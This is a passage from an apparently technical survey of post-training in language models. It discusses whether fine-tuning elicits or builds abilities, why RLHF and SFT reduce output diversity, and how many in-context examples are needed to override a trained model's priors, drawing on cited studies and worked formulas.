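In the Llama models, post-training helped with instructions much more than with examples, as expected. But the OLMo-2 base model already followed these instructions 82% of the time, better than it did with ten examples, and post-training added little. Yet the base model's instruction vectors were poor, so a stronger vector after SFT and DPO doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability. The model may now do in a few heads what it previously did in a more scattered way. Post-training also didn't reduce these models' performance on few-shot prompts, though the tasks had answers the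 models already tended to predict.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* places the change at a different point. Both base and post-trained OLMo-2 models form a summary of the instruction at its last token, before they have read the input. Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how information flows through the later layers and concluded that the summary doesn't determine which pathway processes the input until the model has been instruction-tuned. On this account, the base model forms the summary but can't use it, which at first seems to contradict the steering result.

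The two experiments examine different positions, however. One reads the model's state at the end of the instruction, and the other intervenes at the end of the whole prompt. A base model might summarize an instruction properly but often fail to move the summary to the end of the prompt, where it is needed, and still be able to act on it if an experimenter inserts it there. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly. The 82% means that the connection must already work in the base model for many short tasks, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues' description of instruction tuning as "indispensable" here seems too strong.

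### Making an assistant out of examples

If post-training mostly brings out what is already in the base model, a good prompt should be able to replace much of it. In 2023, the LIMA project suggested that fine-tuning teaches a model little beyond a style for talking to users, an idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. To look for direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 queries and compared each token it chose with the base model's ranking of tokens given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were concentrated near the start of answers and in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The facts in the answers mostly came at positions where the two models' choices matched.

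These percentages overstate how similar the base model is to the chat model, because at every position the base model continues text that the chat model has written. The remaining 8% would be about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer, and one of those may determine whether the model answers the question or makes up another question. Comparing only top choices also misses changes in probability. A top token that goes from 40% to 99% counts as unchanged, although the model will now almost never produce anything else there.

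Lin and colleagues' practical test is called URIAL. It is a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general rules for an assistant and three worked questions and answers. The answers open in a friendly way, proceed through a numbered list and end with a summary. One of them responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money, by declining and offering better advice. With GPT-4 and ChatGPT grading answers from 1 to 5, base models given this prompt came out as follows:

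- Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version.
- Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the version with RLHF.
- Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, against 4.47 for the version with RLHF.

Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 without examples and only 3.18 with ordinary examples that had plain answers. Lin and colleagues still expected tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

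*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. On Llama-2-70B, the URIAL prompt again nearly matched tuning, scoring 7.11 against 7.20. On Llama-3-70B, the prompt scored 6.40 and the tuned model 8.74. OpenAI also gave the researchers access to the base version of GPT-4, which scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the released GPT-4. Most of that gap came from the second turn, where the base model scored 5.04 and the released model 9.03, while the first-turn scores differed by one point.

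Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. Under those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did well under nearly any sampling settings.

The examples mainly conveyed style. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions from URIAL's three examples and kept the answers, Mistral scored 6.94 and Llama-3.1-8B 6.83, almost the same as with complete examples. Keeping only the questions made both models perform worse than they did with no examples. Pairing each question with the answer to another one also hurt performance, much more than random labels tend to in classification. With six of these mismatched examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13. A model that sees questions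 followed by irrelevant answers apparently continues the pattern by giving irrelevant answers too.

Adding examples to the prompt helped up to somewhere between 10 and 30, then made no further improvement. Comparing prompted base models with official assistants is still uneven, because the assistants were trained on far more data than fits in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the base models on examples from the dataset that supplied the prompts. For Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting gave nearly identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting.

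The methods diverged on the second turn. Although every example was a single question with a single answer, models fine-tuned on them got better at follow-up questions as the number of examples grew. Prompted models got worse and ended up below the base model with no examples. Putting two-turn examples in the prompt recovered some of this loss, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44. Prompted models probably copy the format of the examples, including ending each exchange after one answer, whereas fine-tuning on the same text teaches something more general about answering.

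### Do tuned models succeed on the same tasks?

Chat quality depends partly on style, which makes it a favorable test for prompting. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, used tasks with definite answers. They instruction-tuned 90 models from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B or Mistral 7B, each on 20,000 items drawn from 37 of the datasets behind FLAN. They compared each tuned model, prompted without examples, to its base model, prompted with examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. The table has some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, averaged over three training runs.

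| Task | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 34% | 37% | 81% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 42% | 65% | 82% |
| StoryCloze (pick the ending of a story) | 51% | 82% | 82% |
| SocialIQA (questions about social situations) | 37% | 64% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 1% | 58% | 51% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 15% | 14% | 13% |

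The correlation is not strong evidence, because some tasks are harder than others and two unrelated models would probably do worse on the same ones. Tuning did much better than a few examples on SNLI and BoolQ, which were in the tuning data. On the tasks in the last three rows, which were not in that data, a few examples did as well as tuning or slightly better. Neither helped on tracking shuffled objects, where guessing gets 14%. Guessing would score 25% on the math task, so the base model, at 1%, was evidently not giving answers in a form that could be counted. Examples fixed that and also showed that the model could do a fair amount of arithmetic.

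Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained models to write two examples of a task before answering it, then gave those examples to the base model. With them, the base model scored 52% on the math problems, close to the 58% it scored with real examples. A tuned model can therefore write examples that help about as much as a user's would. On SNLI, the generated examples helped no more than the real ones.

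From these results they conclude that a tuned model's abilities are bounded by its pretraining data, with some added influence from the tuning data. That influence is large where it applies. The tuned model's SNLI score rose from near chance to 81%, and it scored 62% on QNLI, a related task absent from its tuning data, where the base model with examples was at chance. The tuning was also very light, a single pass over 20,000 items with no preference training or RLVR, so the results can't establish a limit on what heavier post-training might add.

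### Eliciting an ability or building one

The view that post-training elicits existing abilities is well supported where an easier intervention gets the same result. If examples in the prompt raise a base model's math score from 1% to 58%, the model already had the math ability. Similarly, if a borrowed vector makes a base model translate, the model already had the ability to translate. But when examples fail, as on SNLI, the ability may be missing, or it may be present but hard to elicit with a few lines of text. A base model's failure on a few-shot prompt therefore doesn't establish that tuning built the skill from scratch.

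Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies what instruction tuning is supposed to add. Little here suggests that ordinary instruction tuning gives a model much new knowledge. It does appear to connect written requests to skills more reliably, and to produce habits that are hard to reproduce with a prompt, such as carrying on sensibly into a second turn or staying coherent when sampled at a high temperature. Whether to call this elicitation is partly a matter of taste, because the connection between request and skill already existed before training but was unreliable. In Llama-2-7B, it worked 58% of the time before training and 77% after.

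Whether fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has or teaches new ones also depends on the stage of training. Lambert describes SFT as teaching format and the basis of instruction following, and preference training as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in capability. Almost all the evidence for elicitation comes from these two stages. Elicitation is a less accurate description of models that have had a great deal of RLVR, because in the movie-quotation experiments partial credit taught behavior that was almost absent at the start.

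The attention heads that identify a task from in-context examples look much the same before and after post-training. So when an assistant uses its examples less than its base model did, damage to these heads is probably not the cause. More likely, what post-training added, including a stronger prior, competes with them.

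## How fine-tuning and preference training narrow the range of outputs

Post-trained models often have strong priors, meaning that they put most of their probability on a few answers before the prompt includes any examples. This affects how much the examples can change the output. Strong priors are easiest to see on tasks where no answer is better than another. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. The post-trained versions chose 7 much more often, and Meta's own assistant chose it most of the time. On a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

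Being predictable can hurt a model's performance. West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and searched the most likely spot. A player hiding at random would escape in about 86% of rounds. The base model with 70 billion parameters escaped in 75.5%, a version with SFT alone in 53.1%, and three versions with both SFT and preference training in 31 to 35%. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

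Researchers call this narrowing a loss of output diversity, meaning that a model's answers to the same prompt vary less across repeated samples. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF made a model's outputs more alike, both for a single input and across different inputs.

### Fine-tuning copies the spread of its data

The SFT loss for each training item is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen response. Suppose that for the lukewarm movie review, the model gives 60% to "positive", 30% to "mixed" and 10% to "negative". If the chosen response is "positive", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and it reaches zero only when "positive" has all the probability. Training on this item therefore lowers the probability of "mixed", although nobody judged "mixed" to be wrong.

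Over a whole dataset, the effect can be milder. If 700 of a thousand similar reviews are labeled "positive" and 300 "mixed", and the model can't tell which review will get which label, the total loss is lowest when it gives "positive" a 70% probability and "mixed" 30%. SFT narrows the range of outputs if the chosen responses vary less than the base model's own, or if the model sees the same items so often that it memorizes one answer to each. SFT can also widen the range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too uniform or too varied compared with the target data, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

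Narrowing is still the more likely result for an assistant, because SFT responses often come from a small team with shared guidelines or from a few other models, while pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers.

### The target of preference training

The penalty in RLHF ties the model to a reference model, usually its own SFT version. For a single prompt, training maximizes

```
average reward  −  β × KL(model, reference)
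```

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the responses y that the model writes, of log[model(y) / reference(y)]. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

```
optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z
```

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes −β × KL(model, optimum) + β × log Z. The model has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best the model can do is to make the divergence zero by matching the optimum exactly. DPO is derived from the same formula and so has the same target. The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the reference model's probability as the prior and the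 exponential of the reward in place of the evidence.

Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z:

```
optimum(A) / optimum(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] × exp([reward(A) − reward(B)] / β)
```

Suppose that A and B are equally likely under the reference model and that A's reward is higher by 0.1. In the usual reward model, that gap means that about 52.5% of raters would prefer A. If β is 0.1, A should be e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as B after training, so the model should produce A 73% of the time. If β is 0.01, A should be about 22,000 times as likely, and B would turn up only about once in 22,000 samples even though raters are almost evenly split.

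GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take this further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse is the shrinking of a distribution onto one or a few of its peaks, or modes. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the same gap makes A more than 10⁴³ times as likely as B. They argue that when the penalty is weak, a collapsed distribution is the optimal solution to the objective, so better optimization or more data would not prevent it.

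*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an exponential is never zero and every response the reference model could produce therefore keeps some probability. The disagreement is only about the meaning of "collapse", since a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ remains possible but will in practice never be sampled.

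When two responses have equal rewards, the exponentials cancel and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. This is the normal case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1, so a correct solution that the base model rarely uses does not become more likely relative to one it uses often. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favored.

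That result is more extreme than the formula predicts, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds. The process of training probably supplies the rest. Suppose the model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.2, and wrong answers the remaining 0.2, so that the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer's raw score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

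```
common correct answer:   0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.12
rare correct answer:     0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.04
wrong answers:           0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16
```

The more common answer's lead in probability over a less common one grows even though both earn the same reward. A KL penalty counters this drift, but only slightly if the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the drift to maximizing average reward, and says developers have to tune the KL penalty to counter it.

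To counter this narrowing, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel that model's bias against them. With this change, many runs produced "1" and "2" about equally often.

It is less clear how closely ordinary training approaches the theoretical optimum. The same researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on open-ended requests with two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer stayed at 4.0 with one and fell to 3.9 with the other, well within the margin of error, though a measure of similarity in meaning showed a modest loss of diversity. Training often stops long before the model reaches the distribution that the formula describes, so the factor of 10⁴³ applies to that distribution and does not predict the behavior of any released model.

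### Disagreement among raters

Some questions have no single best answer, and one might want the model to reflect how opinion divides. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard RLHF objective generally fails to achieve this, even when the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one response and training maximizes reward with no penalty, the model will always give that response.

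Adding the KL penalty makes the result depend on the reference model as well as the raters. With β set to 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's, so they match the raters' odds only if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If 70% of raters prefer A and the reference model's odds for A are 80 to 20, the products are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, so the trained model gives A about 90% of the time. The trained model can even go against the majority. If only 30% of raters prefer A but the reference model's odds for A are 99 to 1, the trained model still gives A about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this distortion preference collapse, in which a minority view has almost no effect on the trained model's output.

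Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference models' preferences within a pair were mostly close to 0 or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance in the reference models' preferences. Each added token lowers a response's probability, so a short response can be vastly more probable than a long one that expresses the same opinion. If length is the cause, the measurement shows lopsided preferences between particular strings of text, which is weaker evidence about opinions.

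One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, so that the optimal model matches the split in raters' preferences exactly. Applied directly to OPT-1.3B, this produced text that didn't read as natural language. A workable version kept the reference model to identify which responses are meaningful, and cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The reference model therefore introduces bias but also keeps the output fluent.

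### Raters' liking for typical text

The rewards themselves may favor common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model a rater's score as the true quality of a response plus a bonus for typicality:

```
reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log reference(y)
```

The base model's log-probability stands in for how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

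```
optimum(y)  is proportional to  reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)
```

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and its exponent is above 1 whenever raters prefer typical text at all. For example, a base model might give three equally funny jokes about coffee probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and cubing and rescaling the probabilities gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Without the raters' preference, the probabilities would not change, so even a small preference for typical text shifts probability toward the most typical joke.

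To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness score and checked whether the more typical one got the higher helpfulness score. The more typical response tended to score higher, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is stronger evidence of a correlation than of a bias, because two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign clear prose a higher probability. Part of α could therefore reflect real differences in quality. The sharpening would happen either way, because the formula depends only on what raters reward.

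### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that changes only the prompt, not the model's weights. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is the best-known joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied set when the user asks for several with probabilities.

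In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Much of the base model's range must therefore remain after post-training, since a change of wording can bring it back.

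However, lists written in one response also have typical patterns. When West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in one response, the post-trained models' numbers were much more evenly spread than when they gave one at a time, but the models avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats. The base models' lists most often did too, while the post-trained models' lists most often had none.

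*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap between describing and sampling. When a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option's log-probability was more than 14 above the next, which is odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, helps little in such cases, because doubling it would reduce a gap of 14 to 7, which is still odds of about 1,100 to one.

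### The chat template as a trigger

Leaving out the chat template restores some of the lost range. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template's role markers and special tokens, keeping the weights and sampling settings the same. Across nine tasks, outputs were more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the diversity score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. In another test, a model asked 1,024 times for a random news item wrote overwhelmingly about science with the template, and about sports, health, politics and other topics without it.

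The layout mattered more than the exact tokens. Yun and colleagues replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, then tried a version with only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Diversity improved somewhat but stayed well below what the bare instruction produced. Raising the temperature also increased diversity less with the template than without it. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a chat layout is strong evidence that an assistant's reply comes next, and post-training has narrowed the model's distribution over such replies.

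These comparisons are flawed because a chat model may not treat the text as a request without its template, and rambling or off-topic answers also count as diverse. On school math problems, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 39% with the template it was trained on and 24% without it.

Yun and colleagues also ran a fairer test, fine-tuning the same base model on the same data with no template. This model's outputs were more diverse than those of the model that had trained and answered in the template, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.50 on factual questions and 0.53 compared with 0.42 on creative writing prompts. On the two short-story tasks the scores hardly differed, at 0.40 compared with 0.36 and 0.39 compared with 0.38. The model trained without the template also did better on the math problems, at 44%. So the template has an effect of its own, but a smaller and less consistent one than the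 first experiment suggests.

### Following diversity through the training stages

The mechanisms described so far should narrow outputs at nearly every stage. The saved checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models let researchers measure how much each stage contributes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between pairs of vectors.

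The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think is a reasoning model, while Instruct answers directly. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR straight to the base model, in six variants with different rewards. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
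|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Average diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The estimated number of distinct answers in a set of 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The answers became more alike in content but not in wording, since the variety of words and phrases stayed level or increased. For story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers of any single story would probably consider the change an improvement.

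Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's written reasoning was making its answers less diverse. They report that making the model skip the reasoning recovered no diversity on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their detailed results support this conclusion for most other tasks, but summarization is an exception. When Think summarized news articles without reasoning, its diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22, not far below the base model's 0.28, while the quality of the summaries dropped sharply.

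### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A model's outputs will look less diverse when it makes fewer mistakes, because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Suppose a base model solves a math problem in 9 of 16 attempts and fails in a different way in each of the other 7, while the post-trained model solves it in 15. The average distance between answers will fall even if the correct solutions are as varied as before.

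For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only. A drop that also appears among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the removal of errors. The split varied widely:

- On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop was real narrowing.
- On math problems, it was 57 to 64%.
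- On one set of coding problems it was 38%, and on another less than 10%.

The low figures for code may be underestimates, because the main measure is designed for prose. A comparison of program structure found that Think's correct solutions were rather uniform even on the second set.

Even narrowing among correct answers reduces what users gain from sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in which RLVR often improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Narrowing is also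 harmful when people legitimately disagree. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

### Which stage does the most

Earlier studies conflict on which training stage reduces output diversity most. Karouzos and colleagues report that some researchers found the largest loss at SFT, in reasoning tasks, while others found it at DPO or the reward stage, in storytelling and other creative work. One group found that SFT had very little effect. West and Potts's results fit the view that later stages have a larger effect, because the SFT-only version of Llama 3.1 usually stayed closest to the base model.

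The Olmo results suggest that these studies could all be right about their own models. Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods, but with different data. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and used a similar number of examples from more varied sources. This stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. SFT therefore narrowed the outputs with one dataset and widened them with another, which fits the earlier point that it copies the spread of its data.

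The effect of a training stage also depends on the model entering it. If a model's responses are already much alike, DPO has little contrast between preferred and rejected responses to learn from, which would explain why Instruct lost 23 points during DPO and Think lost only 4.

The data mix mainly explains when the loss happens, since the two lines finished within a few points of each other. Even that explanation is based on one model family of one size. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT data from more than one or two models, but they did not vary the number of source models separately. The two datasets also differed in whether they contained reasoning and in the kinds of tasks covered.

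RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so under the theory it should have caused severe narrowing. But the RL-Zero models had changed little. They solved 50 to 61% of the school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and they may have kept their range partly because they had learned less. In the Instruct line, where reinforcement learning started from a more capable model, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same problems.

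## Why a narrowed model may need more examples to change its behavior

The formula for the optimum of preference training applies to each prompt separately, including prompts that contain examples. It therefore gives the odds of one behavior over another after any number of examples.

### The price of a reward gap, in examples

Take a review full of praise. Behavior A is to label it "positive". Behavior B is to label it "negative", as a prompt with swapped labels demonstrates. In logarithms, the formula becomes

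```
log-odds of A in the trained model  =  log-odds of A in the reference model  +  gap / β
```

Preference training adds A's reward minus B's, divided by the KL penalty's weight β, to the reference model's log-odds of A over B. Examples of B in the prompt lower the reference model's log-odds of A. But if they don't change the difference in reward, preference training adds the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

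With a gap of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, the constant is 6, which multiplies the odds of A by e⁶, or about 403. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose A or B when it has no examples, and each example of B multiplies the odds of B by 4. A single example makes the reference model favor B by 4 to 1. The trained model starts at 403 to 1 in favor of A. After four examples it still favors A, by 403/256, or 1.6 to 1. After five, it favors B by 2.5 to 1.

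The number of examples needed is the constant divided by the logarithm of each example's factor, rounded up. Here, 6/1.39 is about 4.3, so five examples are needed. Examples also multiply the odds, so even an extreme default takes fewer of them than one might expect. Halving β doubles the constant to 12 and raises the starting odds to about 163,000 to 1, but nine examples are enough to overcome them. Overcoming the factor of 10⁴³ from the previous section would take 73.

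### When the constant would not be constant

The weakest assumption is that the gap stays the same regardless of the examples. A rater who sees three swapped labels may well prefer the response that follows them, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters that they could infer the task from a series of labeled reviews. If the gap shrinks or reverses as examples accumulate, preference training makes the model switch to B after fewer examples. A constant gap is more plausible when few prompts in the preference data contain examples. But then the training objective does little to directly constrain behavior on few-shot prompts, and the same gap applies to them only if the network happens to generalize that way.

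The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which it often doesn't. The derivation doesn't cover SFT, which has no reward gap or penalty. If every chosen response to a kind of prompt is A, the log-odds of A keep growing until training ends.

The assumption that every example counts equally is false for at least some models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a behavior it would normally avoid. They also steered the model, adding to its internal state a vector that pointed toward or away from the behavior. Their curve for the demonstrated behavior is

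```
log-odds of B  =  start  +  steering  +  c × n^d
```

where n is the number of examples, c sets their strength, and d is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the curve's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on five sets of yes-or-no personality questions. On financial sentences with flipped sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96. The curve also predicted well how many examples the model needed before B became the likelier answer.

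Diminishing returns increase the number of examples needed to overcome a constant. If d were 0.5 and the first example still had a factor of 4, a constant of 6 would take 19 examples to overcome instead of 5, and a constant of 12 would take 75 instead of 9.

These experiments closely resemble the derivation's setup, because steering adds a constant to the log-odds and moves the whole learning curve. But the constant came from a vector that the researchers added, and the result does not imply that preference training acts the same way. Very strong vectors pushed the answers toward chance, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

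Earlier examples may also lose influence as newer ones arrive, as coin flips did in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. With enough forgetting, a moderate preference could become impossible to override. If the evidence for B faded at the rate they fitted to the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the total could never exceed 1.39/(1 − 0.47), or 2.6, and no number of examples would overcome a constant of 6. At the base version's slower rate, the limit would be 11.6, and six examples would be enough. Applying their numbers here is speculative, because they come from guesses about a coin whose bias changed halfway.

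### A shifted line or a flattened one

Post-training might instead weaken each example's effect on the odds, say from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2. As with the swapped labels earlier, we can't tell the two changes apart by the number of examples needed for a switch, but we can by plotting the log-odds of A against the number of examples of B. The reference model's line falls by 1.39 per example. Adding a constant raises the line without changing its slope, while weakening the examples makes it less steep.

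A flatter slope alone would not delay the switch here, because the model starts at even odds and even a weak first example makes B more likely than A. A flatter slope delays the switch only when the starting odds already favor A, so a realistic alternative to a pure shift combines a smaller shift with a flatter slope. The table gives the log-odds of A, with positive numbers favoring A.

| Examples of B | Reference model | Shifted by 6 | Shifted by 3, with half the slope |
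|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −2.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −6.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −13.9 | −7.9 | −3.9 |

Both trained models switch at the fifth example, and their probabilities of B after ten examples, 99.96% and 98%, look similar. The difference in slope is clear only in the log-odds.

With a shift, the model needs a fixed number of extra examples, after which it responds to further examples as it did before training. Flattening multiplies the number of examples needed, for example from 20 to 40. If the loss of sensitivity is general, flattening could also affect tasks on which training never favored any answer.

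### What the fitted curves support

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the Bayesian account into a curve that one can fit to a model before and after tuning. In the two-task case, its log-odds form is

```
log-odds of the demonstrated task  =  log(prior odds)  +  n × K × log(P⁺ / P⁻)
```

P⁺ is the probability of an example under the task it demonstrates, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. K, called efficiency, scales how much each example counts. If post-training only shifts the line, it changes the prior odds but not the product of K and log(P⁺/P⁻). If it flattens the line, the product falls.

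The experiments began with small transformers pretrained on the artificial language that Xie and colleagues had designed, using text from five equally common hidden sources. The fitted priors for the five sources were roughly equal, as expected. The models then received SFT on text from only one source. After enough SFT, the prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Light SFT mostly changed the prior, while heavier SFT also changed the probabilities within the other sources.

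DPO on the same models gave a less clear result. Arora and colleagues used text from one source as the preferred response and text from the others as the rejected response, with no examples in the training prompts. This lowered P⁺ for all five sources, including the preferred one. That can happen because DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can grow while both probabilities fall. Every curve they tried fitted worse as DPO went on. The derivation above concerns preference training, but the clearest support here for the shifted line comes from SFT, which is a weakness in the case for it.

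They compared the base and Instruct versions of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six datasets and concluded that tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of each task. They also found that enough examples could bring back behavior that training had made less likely, which is consistent with both kinds of line.

The fitted values are less consistent than the conclusion suggests. On four of the six datasets, K in the Instruct model was 24 to 56% of its base value, which on its own would flatten the line. K rose on the other two, including LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where it went from 0.03 to 1.54. The base model's P⁺ on LogiQA was 0.23, about what guessing among four options would give, so its curve probably gave little information about K.

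P⁺ also changed, rising on five of the six datasets, and Arora and colleagues don't report P⁻, so readers cannot calculate the slopes. On one set of personality questions, K fell from 0.160 to 0.067 while P⁺ rose from 0.62 to 1.00. Suppose P⁻ was 0.38 in the base model. The slope could then have become steeper or flatter, depending on whether P⁻ in the Instruct model was below or above 0.31.

It is also unclear how far to trust the Bayesian curve's fitted parameters, because other curves sometimes fit about as well. On the small transformers, the Bayesian curve was the best at predicting the rest of the data from the first 5%. But on seven tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, three curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

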